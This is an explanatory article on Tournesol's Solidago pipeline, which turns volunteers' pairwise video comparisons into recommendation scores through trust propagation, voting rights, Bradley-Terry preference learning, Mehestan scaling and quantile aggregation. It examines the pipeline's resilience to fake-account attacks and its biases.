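# Tournesol's Solidago pipeline, open-source code and public comparison dataset

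## Tournesol's platform, published code and transparency commitments

Tournesol is a non-profit platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which ones recommendation algorithms should show to more people. Its open-source software, Solidago, turns these judgments into a score for each video. Tournesol then recommends videos on its website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube.

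The Tournesol Association, based in Switzerland, runs the platform. The researcher Lê Nguyên Hoang is first author of its main papers, and several co-authors come from EPFL, the Swiss federal university of technology in Lausanne. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, EPFL and two startups, PolyConseil and Kleis, contributed code. The project's code repository includes donation and crowdfunding links.

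### What a contributor does

A contributor is anyone with a Tournesol account who compares videos. The project's papers also call contributors "users" or "voters". Contributors pick two videos and move a slider towards the one they would rather have an algorithm recommend. This judgment is called a comparison, and the slider's position records it as a whole number from −10 to 10. A negative value favours the first video, a positive value favours the second, and zero means neither is preferred.

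In *Tournesol*, the project's founding paper, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explained why they did not ask contributors for ratings on a fixed scale. Contributors might overuse the ends of the scale, and different people might mean different things by the same number. For example, a mathematics video with very rigorous reviewers could get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video on another subject with more lenient reviewers.

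By default there is one question, whether a video "should be largely recommended", and a contributor can stop there. The founding paper lists nine optional criteria:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks
- entertaining and relaxing

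Tournesol wrote a description of each criterion, but the founding paper predicted that most people would go by the name alone. This is a problem for criteria like "resilience to backfiring risks", which is supposed to mean that a video is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers.

Contributors also choose, video by video, what to publish. If a contributor has marked both videos in a comparison as public, Tournesol releases the comparison under the contributor's name. Otherwise, it stays on Tournesol's server but still counts towards scores. In a second paper titled *Tournesol*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who wants to promote a video that criticises their government or employer but fears retaliation.

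Anyone can open an account on Tournesol, which exposes the platform to Sybil attacks, in which somebody gains influence by creating many fake accounts. To limit this, Tournesol gives accounts unequal weight. Contributors are pretrusted if they have a validated email address at a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as epfl.ch or who.int, but not Gmail. Most people have no such address, so contributors can also vouch for one another. By vouching, a contributor states that another account belongs to a real, trustworthy person who, in Tournesol's version, must have no other active account. Solidago uses pretrust and vouches to compute a trust score from 0 to 1, which represents how confident the platform can be that an account is authentic.

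Solidago uses the trust score to compute the voting right, which also ranges from 0 to 1 and is the weight one contributor has in the score of one video. It infers a video's individual score from one contributor's comparisons alone, then combines everyone's individual scores into a global score. Most of the project's security claims concern Lipschitz resilience, a guarantee that a contributor can move a result by at most a constant L times their voting right.

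### The repositories and their licences

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the main GitHub repository to 23 March 2021. The repository holds the server software, written with the Python framework Django; the website's interface, written with the JavaScript library React; the browser extension; and the Solidago package. By spring 2025 it had 35 tagged versions, 49 forks (copies other people made to work on) and 140 open issues. Tournesol had eight GitHub repositories in June 2024, including a mobile app, an archived Twitter bot and the files for hosting its own web-traffic statistics.

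Anyone can also install Solidago from PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, and use it without the rest of the platform. According to the package's PyPI page, Tournesol's *Solidago* (2023), a script publishes a new release whenever developers merge a new version number into the main branch. The package includes tests and two ready-made experiments on synthetic data, one on resilience and one on engagement bias.

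Different parts of Tournesol have different licences. Solidago is under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), version 3 or later, as stated on its PyPI page and in the repository's README, where the copyright years run to 2025. The project's 2024 paper on Solidago lists the stricter Affero licence (AGPL) instead, but the notice distributed with the code is the one that applies.

The difference between the AGPL and the LGPL matters for a project about transparency. Under the AGPL, anyone who runs a modified version as an online service must offer its source code to the service's users. The LGPL's obligations apply only to those who distribute copies, so a company could run a modified Solidago on its own servers without sharing its changes.

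Tournesol licenses the browser extension under version 3 only of the LGPL. Ecosyste.ms lists the main repository's licence as "other", which would fit a repository whose parts have different licences. In 2021, the public dataset had a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which allows reuse with attribution and under the same terms.

Tournesol released version 3.8.2 of its Chrome extension in April 2025, with changes including a more flexible layout for recommendations on YouTube's home page. It updated the Firefox extension to version 3.11.2 on 7 May 2026. The Firefox extension had 1,707 users that month, so few people see these recommendations inside YouTube.

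### From the slider to a recommendation

After watching a video, someone with the extension can compare it with another one immediately or add it to a "rate later" list. Once they set the slider, the browser sends the judgment to Tournesol's server, where the back end stores the contributor, the two videos, the criterion and the value. If they compare the same pair again, only the newer value counts.

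A scoring run takes the stored comparisons through six modules, one criterion at a time. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, part of the software's technical documentation, names them:

| Module | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Trust propagation | a trust score for each account |
| Preference learning | individual scores from each contributor's comparisons |
| Voting rights | each contributor's weight on each video |
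| Scaling | individual scores on a common scale |
| Aggregation | one global score per video |
| Post-processing | scores between −100 and 100, for display |

The website uses the global scores to rank videos. In the 2021 version, visitors could set a weight for each quality criterion, and the site ordered videos by the weighted sum of their scores. The extension shows Tournesol's recommendations on the YouTube home page, including to people without a Tournesol account.

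In an August 2023 revision of the 2022 paper, Hoang and colleagues reported that the platform, which had over 7,000 contributors, ran on a server with four processor cores and no graphics processor. According to the 2024 paper on Solidago, a run takes 40 minutes. The small server limits which algorithms the project can use, and speed is one reason the scaling module calibrates against at most 100 active contributors rather than everyone. Outsiders can also run the code without a data centre.

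### From Licchavi to Solidago

The software behind the first scores, in 2021, had no such sequence of modules. Hoang and colleagues used a framework called Licchavi, which finds all the individual and global scores at once by minimising a single loss function. A loss function is a formula that measures how badly a set of candidate scores does, and this one had three parts:

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{(v,w,r)}\ell(\theta_{nv}-\theta_{nw},\,r)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{v}w_{nv}\,|\theta_{nv}-\rho_v|\;+\;\nu\lambda\sum_{v}\rho_v^2$$

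Here $\theta_{nv}$ is contributor $n$'s individual score for video $v$, $\rho_v$ is the video's global score, and $r$ is the contributor's slider position when comparing videos $v$ and $w$, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The sum containing $\ell$ grows when individual scores fit badly with the contributor's own comparisons, and the sum containing $|\theta_{nv}-\rho_v|$ grows when they differ more from the global scores. The squared term pulls global scores towards zero, so that a few people's comparisons cannot give a video a high score. The constants $\lambda$ and $\nu$ weight these terms, and Tournesol set both to 1.

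The protection against manipulation came mainly from the absolute value in the middle of the formula. Because the formula penalised distance rather than its square, a contributor pulled on a global score with the same force whether their own score was close to it or far from it. The founding paper calls this principle "one contributor, one unit force". With a great many contributors, the global score becomes the median of the individual scores. The weight $w_{nv}$ depended on effort. Someone who had compared a video $R$ times got a weight of $R/(3+R)$, which is half of the maximum after three comparisons and three quarters after nine. The paper acknowledges that the existing theorem on strategyproofness, the property that honest answers are a contributor's best strategy, did not quite apply to Tournesol's setting.

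The formula's comparison term had a flaw. It was $\ell(t,r)=\ln(1+e^{tr})$, where $t$ is the difference between the two videos' scores and $r$ is the position of the contributor's slider. Leaving the slider in the middle ($r=0$) meant that the two videos were equally good, but the term then equals $\ln 2$ whatever the scores are, so this answer had no more effect than not answering.

The formula also assumed that everyone uses the slider in the same way, but in the founding paper's data, one of two contributors who had rated similar videos stayed close to the middle while the other went for the extremes. Under Licchavi, this difference in habit would count as a difference of opinion. Contributors without a verified account had no influence on global scores.

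The 2022 paper split the problem into four steps that address each of the difficulties. The first assigns voting rights using both email domains and vouches, so people without a trusted address get some say. The second turns comparisons into individual scores with a different statistical model, which treats a zero as evidence that two videos are close. The third scales the scores to correct for contributors' slider habits, and the fourth aggregates them and prepares them for display. Global scores no longer affect the initial estimate of what a contributor thinks, as they did under Licchavi.

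Solidago, which Tournesol has used since September 2023, divides much the same work among six modules. Trust and voting rights became separate modules, as did aggregation and post-processing. A developer can therefore replace one module, for example to try another way of combining scores, without changing the other five.

### The case for openness, and what stays hidden

In Tournesol's founding paper, Hoang and colleagues argue that safety has to begin with the dataset, asserting that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". They reason that a machine-learning system takes its behaviour from its training data, and that the most influential systems learn from whatever people post on the web. Anyone able to post in bulk can therefore steer these systems, and fake accounts are plentiful; the paper cites Facebook's removal of 6 billion within a year. Some training methods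 tolerate a minority of malicious sources, but none can protect against a majority. Hoang and colleagues knew of no large and secure dataset of human ethical judgments, so they concluded that no learning algorithm could yet be safe.

The argument does not fully support that conclusion. The possibility of poisoned data shows that a system is vulnerable, which is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the system's outputs are bad. Tournesol accepts data from anyone who signs up, so its data can be "controlled" only in the sense that the platform limits how much any one person can shift the result. Whether it succeeds depends on the trust scores and voting rights.

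The 2022 paper also argues that no search ranking is neutral, since a search engine that receives the query "climate hoax" must put something at the top. At present, companies or governments mostly decide the order alone and out of public view. Hoang and colleagues point to TikTok's "heating button", which let employees make any video go viral and for years determined 1 to 2% of the platform's recommendations. They would rather give everyone a limited say, through software that anyone can inspect. One inspiration was WeBuildAI, a project in which people involved in a food-donation scheme judged sample cases. An algorithm learned each person's preferences from those judgments, and the learned models then voted on who should receive the food.

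Tournesol said in 2021 that it would make public its source code, its server's statistics and nearly all discussion of bugs and new features. Public comparisons and the list of trusted email domains are open to all, and the downloadable dataset also contains outputs of the algorithms. Private comparisons are hidden, but Solidago uses them together with public ones to compute the global scores, which are public. Instead of email addresses, Solidago receives a yes-or-no mark for whether each account is pretrusted.

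The 2022 paper describes private comparisons as a vulnerability because third parties cannot audit them, and Tournesol therefore halves a contributor's voting right on any video they rate privately. These comparisons are not completely private either, because as of August 2023 the platform did not offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal almost nothing about any one person's data. If only two or three people have compared a video, a change in its published score could reveal a private judgment.

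Community control is also incomplete at the start of the process, where Tournesol's managers decide by hand which email domains count as trusted. They publish the list, but contributors have no vote on it, and the 2022 paper leaves collective control of it to future work.

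## How Solidago weighs contributors and scores each one's videos

Before combining opinions, Solidago assigns a weight to each contributor's judgment and a score to each video that contributor has compared. The trust and voting-rights modules produce the weight, and the preference-learning module produces the scores. The software runs preference learning before voting rights, but neither uses the other's output, so this section covers trust and voting rights together.

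### Trust

The trust module runs an algorithm called LipschiTrust. Tournesol's *Trust propagation* describes it as a more robust variant of PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Vouches take the place of links. Pretrusted contributors start with a trust of 0.8 and everyone else starts with zero, and trust then flows from each contributor to the people they vouch for:

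$$T_n=\min\Big(1,\;P_n+0.8\sum_m \frac{V_{mn}}{5+\sum_k V_{mk}}\,T_m\Big)$$

Here $T_n$ is contributor $n$'s trust score, $P_n$ is their pretrust, and $V_{mn}$ is 1 if contributor $m$ vouches for $n$ and 0 otherwise. The decay factor of 0.8 means that trust loses a fifth of its value each time it passes along a vouch. Since trust scores appear on both sides of the equation, the algorithm starts from the pretrusts and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

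The 5 in the denominator is the "sink". Solidago treats every contributor as if they had already vouched for five people who do not exist. Suppose a pretrusted contributor with trust 0.8 vouches for one newcomer. The newcomer receives 0.8 × 0.8 / 6, or about 0.107. If the contributor then vouches for a second person, each gets 0.8 × 0.8 / 7, or about 0.091. Without the sink, the first newcomer would have had 0.64 and would have lost half of it to the second, which would be a good reason not to vouch for anybody else. The price is that a single vouch is worth little. (The 2024 paper on Solidago sets pretrust at 1 in its text, which would make the first figure 0.133; the software's documented default is 0.8.)

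In that paper, Hoang and colleagues prove that a contributor's vouches add at most four times the contributor's own trust to everyone else's trust scores combined, however many people they vouch for and however those people vouch in turn. At most 80% of the contributor's trust reaches the people they vouch for, at most 80% of that reaches the people vouched for next, and so on, and the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A dishonest contributor with a trust of 0.8 can therefore create at most 3.2 units of trust, whether they spread it over ten fake accounts or ten thousand.

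The theorem holds for any decay below 1, and the choice of 0.8 determines how strict its limit is. A decay of 0.5 would limit the added trust to the contributor's own trust, and a decay of 0.9 would allow up to nine times that amount. The theorem takes pretrust as given, so much of the security depends on Tournesol's hand-made list of trusted domains. If somebody registered a hundred addresses at one of those domains, LipschiTrust would give each address a trust of at least 0.8.

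### Voting rights

Most people would have no weight if trust were its only source. Hoang and colleagues call a system that validates only pretrusted users "very exclusive", and Tournesol's contributors had asked for a minimum voting right. Solidago gives them one, but limits how much weight it grants this way on each video.

The rule for contributor $n$ and video $v$ is

$$w_{nv}=p_{nv}\,\max(T_n,\,m_v)$$

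where $p_{nv}$ is 1 if the contributor rates the video publicly and 0.5 if they do so privately. The minimum $m_v$ is the same for everyone who has compared the video. Solidago sets it as high as possible, up to 1, as long as the weight it gives people beyond their trust stays within a cap:

$$\sum_n p_{nv}\,\max(0,\,m_v-T_n)\;\le\;2+0.1\sum_n p_{nv}T_n$$

If three contributors with trust 0.8 and ten with no trust have publicly compared a video, the trust present is 2.4. The cap is then 2 + 0.24 = 2.24, and each of the ten gets a voting right of 0.224. A hundred accounts without trust would have to share the same 2.24. Past a certain point, extra accounts only divide a fixed amount of weight, which limits the effect of a Sybil attack.

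How well this protects a video depends on who else has compared it. The formula gives these results when all ratings are public and each trusted contributor has a trust of 0.8:

| Trusted contributors | Accounts without trust | Cap | Weight of each untrusted account | Untrusted share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.224 | 48% |
| 3 | 100 | 2.24 | 0.0224 | 48% |
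| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 11% |

On a video that no trusted person has compared, two unknown accounts get a full vote each. A video with three trusted raters is also fairly exposed, since a crowd of fake accounts would hold nearly half of the weight. The aggregation module limits how far that weight can move the global score, but voting rights alone do not protect obscure videos very well. Fake accounts also reduce the influence of honest newcomers, who share the same 2.24 in voting rights with them.

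None of these constants follows from a theorem. The 2, the 10% and the halving for private ratings are all policy choices.

### The advantage of an institutional address

One objection is that Tournesol favours people who belong to institutions. A researcher with a university address gets a trust of 0.8 by clicking a link in an email, while someone with a Gmail or Proton address gets zero, however knowledgeable they are. If universities and international organisations employ people with particular views, those views will get more weight. Hoang and colleagues suspect that Tournesol's contributors have large biases.

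Newcomers can gain trust through vouches, but the process is slow. A newcomer needs vouches from eight pretrusted contributors to become as trusted as they are, assuming that each has a trust of 0.8 and vouches for nobody else. A vouch from someone who has received only one vouch is worth about 0.014. Because all trust starts with pretrusted contributors, vouching also reaches their friends and colleagues before it reaches people with no connection to an institution. Hoang and colleagues mention a possible extension that would let institutions vouch for individuals. This would give more people a way to gain trust, but institutions would still control who gets it.

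The minimum voting right does more for people without an institutional address, and it helps them most on videos that few people have compared. In the example with thirteen raters, a person with an institutional address counts about 3.6 times as much as a person without one. On the video with 1,100 raters, the ratio is 80 to 1.

Probably no rule of this kind can avoid the problem altogether, because whatever weight a platform gives to people it knows nothing about, it also gives to fake accounts. Tournesol could choose other constants or find other evidence that someone is real, but the objection still applies to the present system because the replies reduce the advantage of an institutional address without removing it.

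### From comparisons to individual scores

Solidago models each person's preferences with a generalized Bradley-Terry model. Tournesol's *Preference learning* calls this model an "algorithmic representative", which takes part in decisions when the person is too busy to. The original Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, estimates the strength of players or products from a list of wins and losses. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) extended it to comparisons that also record how much one side won by, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*.

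Specifying such a model requires only the distribution of a contributor's answers when two videos are equally good, which Fageot and colleagues call the root law, $f$. If the second video's score exceeds the first's by $t$, the probability of an answer $r$ is proportional to $f(r)e^{rt}$, so a larger gap makes answers in favour of the second video more likely. Tournesol uses a uniform root law on the slider's range, again rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so every position is equally likely when the videos are equally good.

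The uniform law gives simple formulas and keeps answers within bounds, which matters for resilience. Taken literally, though, it describes people oddly, since someone who finds two videos equally good will surely leave the slider near the middle more often than at either end.

Solidago finds one contributor's scores $\theta$ by minimising

$$\frac{0.02}{2}\sum_v\theta_v^2+\sum_{(v,w,r)}\big[\Phi(\theta_w-\theta_v)-r(\theta_w-\theta_v)\big],\qquad \Phi(t)=\ln\frac{\sinh t}{t}$$

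The second sum measures how badly the scores fit the comparisons. The squared term comes from a Gaussian prior, which assumes, before any data is seen, that scores lie around zero. The term's weight of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7, the value used in the software. Fageot and colleagues prove that this kind of loss has exactly one minimum, which standard methods find quickly.

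The slope of $\Phi$, $\coth t-1/t$, gives the model's expected answer for a score gap of $t$. On Tournesol's ten-point slider, a gap of 1 corresponds to about 3, a gap of 5 to about 8, and a gap of 10 to about 9, while no finite gap corresponds to 10.

Suppose a contributor has made only one comparison. If they put the slider halfway, at 5, the two videos get scores of about −0.86 and +0.86. If they push it all the way, to 10, the scores are −5 and +5. Doubling the slider value multiplies the scores by almost six because, at full strength, only the prior keeps them from growing without limit. The weight of the prior therefore matters. Hoang and colleagues considered weights of 0.2 and 0.002 as well as the 0.02 used here. The same full-strength comparison would have given scores of about ±1.6 with a weight of 0.2 and ±16 with 0.002.

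Each contributor's scores sum to zero, so they are relative to the other videos that person has compared. Someone who compares only excellent videos will still give some of them negative scores. The scaling module corrects for this.

Solidago also estimates how uncertain each score is. It raises the score from its best value until the loss has risen by one unit, a conventional threshold, then repeats this while lowering the score, and records the two distances. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a one-unit rise means that the scores are about 2.7 times less probable. The two distances can differ, which suits a model where a full-strength answer means "at least this much better". The 2023 paper left open how best to estimate uncertainty in these models.

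That paper also tested the models on synthetic data, with 500 items and about a fifth of all pairs compared. When the researchers scored continuous judgments with models that allowed only $K$ different answers, the error fell as $K$ grew. Tournesol chose 21 slider positions as a compromise between precision and ease of use. A weak prior gave slightly lower errors than no prior. The simulated judgments came from a uniform model of the same kind, so these results provide little evidence about whether real contributors behave as the model assumes.

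### What monotonicity guarantees

Fageot and colleagues prove that, in their model, a video's score rises when a contributor revises a comparison in its favor and the set of compared pairs stays the same. Without this guarantee, praising a video could lower its score, and contributors would have little reason to trust the system. The proof covers every root law with a Gaussian prior, so it does not depend on Tournesol's particular settings.

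A new comparison raises the winner's score only if the win is larger than the model predicted. Suppose a contributor prefers A to B and B to C, both at full strength. With Tournesol's prior, A gets a score of about 7.1, B gets 0 and C gets about −7.1. The model now predicts an answer of about 9.3 on the slider for A against C. If the contributor says that A is better than C by 5, A's score drops to about 2.7, although A won.

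This makes more sense given that the slider measures distance. An answer of 5 is evidence that A and C are closer than the earlier answers implied. If the contributor had chosen 6, A would have ended up higher. Only a full-strength win is certain not to lower the winner's score, which could surprise a contributor who thinks of each comparison as a vote for the winner.

The same paper proves a form of Lipschitz resilience for individual scores, which limits the damage from a misclick. Changing or adding one comparison moves the list of scores by a total distance of at most $4\sqrt2$ times the variance of the prior, which is about 280 for Tournesol. In the example of a single full-strength comparison, the scores moved by about 7, so the bound is very loose. It also requires the slider to have ends. With a Gaussian root law, which allows answers of any size, a single extreme answer could move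 the scores without limit.

### Videos that a contributor has not compared

In the ordinary model, a video that a contributor has never compared gets a score of zero, even if they have praised twenty others from the same channel. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to infer scores for such videos without losing monotonicity.

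The usual way to generalise is to describe each video by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and to learn how much the contributor values each number. This breaks monotonicity even in simple cases. Suppose video $a$ has the embedding (1, 0) and video $b$ has (2, 0), where the first number might be the amount of mathematics in the video, and a contributor prefers $a$. The model can fit this preference only by putting a lower value on mathematics, which also lowers the score of $a$ because $a$ contains some too. That score can even fall below the score of a third video, with embedding (0, 1), that the contributor has not compared.

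The winner still gains on the loser in this example, because $b$ falls twice as far. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) finds that many comparison-based models, including nonlinear ones, have a weak guarantee of this sort, which it calls local pairwise monotonicity. This guarantee does not prevent the winner's score from dropping below those of other videos.

The 2025 extension adds embeddings to the generalized Bradley-Terry model, and optionally a term that pulls the scores of similar videos together. Fageot and colleagues prove that the resulting model is monotone for "diffusion embeddings". To check whether embeddings qualify, one adds any positive number to the diagonal of the matrix of dot products between all the videos' embeddings, then inverts the matrix. The embeddings qualify if every off-diagonal entry of the inverse is zero or negative and every row of the inverse has a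 positive sum.

A comparison pushes the winning video's score up and the losing video's score down. Some of this effect spreads to similar videos, but with a diffusion embedding the winner's score never ends up lower than it was before the comparison.

In a simple case, each YouTube channel has a score, and each video's score is its channel's score plus a part of its own. This model passes the test, so a contributor's comparisons could inform the scores of other videos from the same channel without losing monotonicity. Adding more categories is not always safe. The paper gives an example with five videos and two overlapping groupings, which could represent channel and topic. Each grouping is safe alone, but together they can lower a video's score when it wins a comparison. Giving enough weight to each video's own part of the score can fix any particular case.

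Randomly chosen embeddings often failed. The researchers tried up to 15 videos and up to 15 features, and failures became much more common as videos outnumbered features, which is normal on a platform like YouTube. Adding an individual part to each score helped considerably.

They also measured accuracy on synthetic data. With 25 videos and 500 comparisons, a model that used both features and individual scores was more accurate than the ordinary model and a model that used features alone. In another experiment, with 20 videos from 10 channels, giving the model each video's channel greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. But the simulated contributors judged videos partly by channel, as the model assumes, so how much Tournesol would gain depends on whether its own contributors do the same.

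Spreading scores along channels would also weaken security, because someone could affect a hundred videos by comparing one of them. In the pipeline that the 2024 paper describes, contributors influence only the videos they have compared, and Hoang and colleagues give security as the reason. Monotonicity guarantees that a comparison affects the winner in the right direction, but it doesn't establish whether one contributor should influence so many videos.

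### Adding ratings

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison-only approach with SCoRa, a model that also accepts direct ratings. SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score it learns along with the others. It interprets a contributor's "7 out of 10" as how far the video lies above that item.

In simulations with a fixed budget of effort, collecting both ratings and comparisons beat collecting either alone, provided that the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. Ratings identify the good candidates with little effort, and comparisons then separate them. This resembles Tournesol's problem, since a recommender mostly needs to get the top of its list right. However, Fageot and colleagues prove only pairwise monotonicity for SCoRa. A better result in a comparison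 never reduces the winner's lead over the loser, but with an arbitrary embedding the winner's own score can still fall.

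## How Solidago combines contributors' scores, and how it performs in simulations

A contributor's scores depend on which videos they have compared and how far they tend to move the slider, so a 2 from one person may not be comparable to a 2 from another. Solidago's last three modules put the scores on a common scale, combine them and prepare them for display.

### Why averaging fails

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four items, which could be videos. All contributors agree on how good the items are, but half score only the first three and the other half only the last three. The first group's scores are the agreed ones minus 1, and the second group's are the agreed ones doubled, plus 2.

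| Video | Agreed score | First group | Second group | Average | Mehestan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | none | −3 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 6 | 6 | 1.17 |

The agreed scores have gaps of 1, 2 and 1, while the averages have gaps of 2, 3 and 4, so the fourth video looks much further ahead than anyone thinks. The averages preserve the order only by luck. If the first group had added 10 to all of its scores, its preferences would be the same, but the averages would be 7, 4, 7 and 6, and the video that everyone considers the worst would tie for first place.

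Allouah and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods that normalise each contributor's scores separately fails when people score different videos. One such method gives each contributor's worst video 0 and their best video 1. In the proof, the videos' true scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each contributor scores the first two videos and one other. That other video is always the contributor's favourite, so it gets a 1 whether its true score is 3 or 1,000. As the number of videos grows, the correlation between the results and the true scores falls to zero.

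### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Allouah and colleagues propose Mehestan, a method that adjusts each contributor's scores using the videos that other people have also scored. The original version first normalises everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two contributors $n$ and $m$, it then takes every pair of videos that both scored, divides the gap between $m$'s two scores by the gap between $n$'s, and averages these ratios. The average is in effect $m$'s vote on how much to stretch $n$'s scores. After stretching the scores, Mehestan uses the same approach to shift them, with $m$'s vote being the average difference between the two contributors' scores on the videos they share.

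In the example, normalising gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. Both groups now put videos 2 and 3 2/3 apart, so neither needs more stretching. The second group scores both videos 1/3 lower than the first, so Mehestan lowers the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises the second's by the same amount. The groups then agree on the shared videos, and the gaps between videos are in the right proportion, 1 to 2 to 1.

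Someone who disagrees with a contributor could use the votes on stretching to shrink that person's scores almost to nothing, which would make them look indifferent between all videos. Mehestan therefore combines the votes with a clipped average. It finds a robust central value, moves any vote more than $LW/4$ away from it to that limit, and takes the mean. Here $W$ is the total weight of the people voting and $L$ is a constant that sets how much one person can affect the result. With $L=0.1$ and voters of weight 1, the limit is 0.5 for 20 voters and 10 for 400. Once enough people take part, the limit no longer affects honest votes and the result is the ordinary mean, which Mehestan needs to put everyone on exactly the same scale.

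Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that everyone shares, provided that any two contributors have scored at least two of the same videos and each of them scored those two differently. Each video also needs enough scorers, and the number that suffices is

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

For the four videos above and $L=0.1$, that is 80 × 4², or 1,280 people with full voting rights per video. The theorem applies only when contributors are unanimous. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with this kind of limit on individual influence can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

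### The reference group, the zero point and the spread

With 7,000 contributors, there are about 24.5 million pairs of contributors, and Mehestan may have to process many pairs of videos for each. Hoang and colleagues therefore use a reference group of up to 100 active, trusted contributors to set the common scale, and fit everyone else to it. This reduces the number of contributor pairs to at most 700,000. In Tournesol's documented settings, a contributor needs an activity level of at least 10 to qualify for the group, and private ratings count for less.

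It makes sense to choose active and trusted people for the group, because someone who has scored three videos shares few pairs with anyone else, and a fake account in the group could distort many people's scores. However, Allouah and colleagues warn that methods built on a set of reference items usually fail to limit individual influence, because results can jump when the set of items or users changes. Solidago's group could have this problem whenever a newly active contributor replaces an existing member.

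Mehestan makes contributors' scores comparable, but the zero point is still arbitrary. The zero point matters because aggregation pulls global scores towards it. Solidago shifts all scores so that the 15% quantile is at zero, which makes about 85% of individual scores positive. This suits contributors who mostly compare videos they consider good, since a video they rank in the bottom half may still be good.

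The last scaling step, standardisation, sets the spread of the scores. Solidago divides all scores by the 90% quantile of their deviations, so that roughly nine in ten deviations are smaller than 1. The zero shift and standardisation each apply the same adjustment to all contributors' scores, so neither changes the order in which any contributor ranks their videos.

### One contributor's pull on a global score

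Even with everyone on one scale, taking the mean score for each video would let one person set the result. If nine people give a video 0, a tenth can bring the mean to 5 by submitting a 50. A median prevents this, except when a video has only one rater, whose score becomes the result. One vote can also shift the median sharply even when many people have voted. If 100 people give a video 0 and another 100 give it 1, the next person can decide which of the two it gets.

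Allouah and colleagues' alternative is the quadratically regularized median, the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n w_{nv}\,|z-\theta_{nv}|$$

where $\theta_{nv}$ is now contributor $n$'s scaled score for video $v$ and $w_{nv}$ is their voting right. As in Licchavi, distance does not change the force of a contributor's pull, which here equals their voting right. The squared term acts as a spring towards zero, with force $z/L$.

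Solidago uses $L=0.1$. If one contributor with a full voting right gives a video a 2, the regularized median is 0.1. Ten such contributors bring it to 1 and twenty to 2, and further supporters with the same score leave it there. This limits a single rater's influence, but it also keeps a good, little-known video close to zero until more people find it.

The spring also gives the method its guarantee. Moving the global score by a distance $d$ takes an extra force of $d/L$, and a contributor has at most a force of $w$ to give, so adding or removing that contributor moves the score by at most $Lw$. This is Lipschitz resilience. In general, if the voting rights change from $w$ to $w'$, the result changes by no more than

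$$L\sum_n |w_n-w'_n|$$

The guarantee holds even when most of a video's raters are malicious, whereas methods that rely on an honest majority offer no protection in that case. It limits the damage but does not prevent it, since malicious accounts that together hold ten full voting rights can still move a score by 1.

Allouah and colleagues also use resilience to protect privacy, by adding random noise proportional to $L$ to each published score. They state that this makes the whole list differentially private, but their bound only limits how far a contributor can move each individual score. Someone who has rated 200 videos can shift all 200 scores a little, and hiding that combined effect would take much more noise than their formula adds.

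### A quantile that favours consensus

Solidago replaces the median with a 20% quantile because Hoang and colleagues want to favour videos that nearly all raters like over videos that a bare majority loves. Suppose seven people with equal voting rights give a video 2 and three give it −1. Ignoring the spring, the median is 2 and the 20% quantile is −1. If only one of the ten had given it −1, both would be 2.

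To get a quantile, one gives different strengths to the upward and downward pulls:

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n w_{nv}\big[a\max(0,\theta_{nv}-z)+b\max(0,z-\theta_{nv})\big]$$

The median has $a=b=1$. For the 20% quantile, people who score the video above $z$ must pull a quarter as hard as people who score it below, so $a=1/4$ and $b=1$. The 80% of the weight above $z$ then balances the 20% below. The formula in Hoang and colleagues' paper swaps the two strengths, which would give the 80% quantile and favour divisive videos. This is probably a slip, because a proof in the paper's appendix has them in the order that fits the stated aim. Tournesol's documentation gives the quantile as 0.2 without listing the strengths.

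If the code follows the stated aim, lowering a video's score is easier than raising it. In the earlier example, three trusted raters with 2.4 in voting rights between them like a video, and a crowd of unknown accounts with 2.24 gives it a very low score. The regularized median would be 0.1 × (2.4 − 2.24), or 0.016, so the crowd would almost cancel out the trusted raters. The regularized 20% quantile would be 0.1 × (0.6 − 2.24), or −0.164, so the crowd would outweigh them.

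### Display and the threshold of 20

Post-processing turns a global score $x$ into the displayed score

$$\frac{100x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}$$

A global score of 1 becomes 71, a score of 2 becomes 89, and no score reaches 100. The function keeps videos in the same order but shrinks the differences between high scores.

Tournesol's threshold for recommending a video is 20. The regularized quantile cannot exceed $L$ times the total upward pull, and this limit determines how many supporters a video needs. The table gives the highest possible displayed score when every rater has a full voting right and wants the video's score to rise.

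| Full voting rights | Upward strength 1 (as printed) | Upward strength 1/4 (20% quantile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 28.7 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 19.6 |
| 9 | 66.9 | 22.0 |

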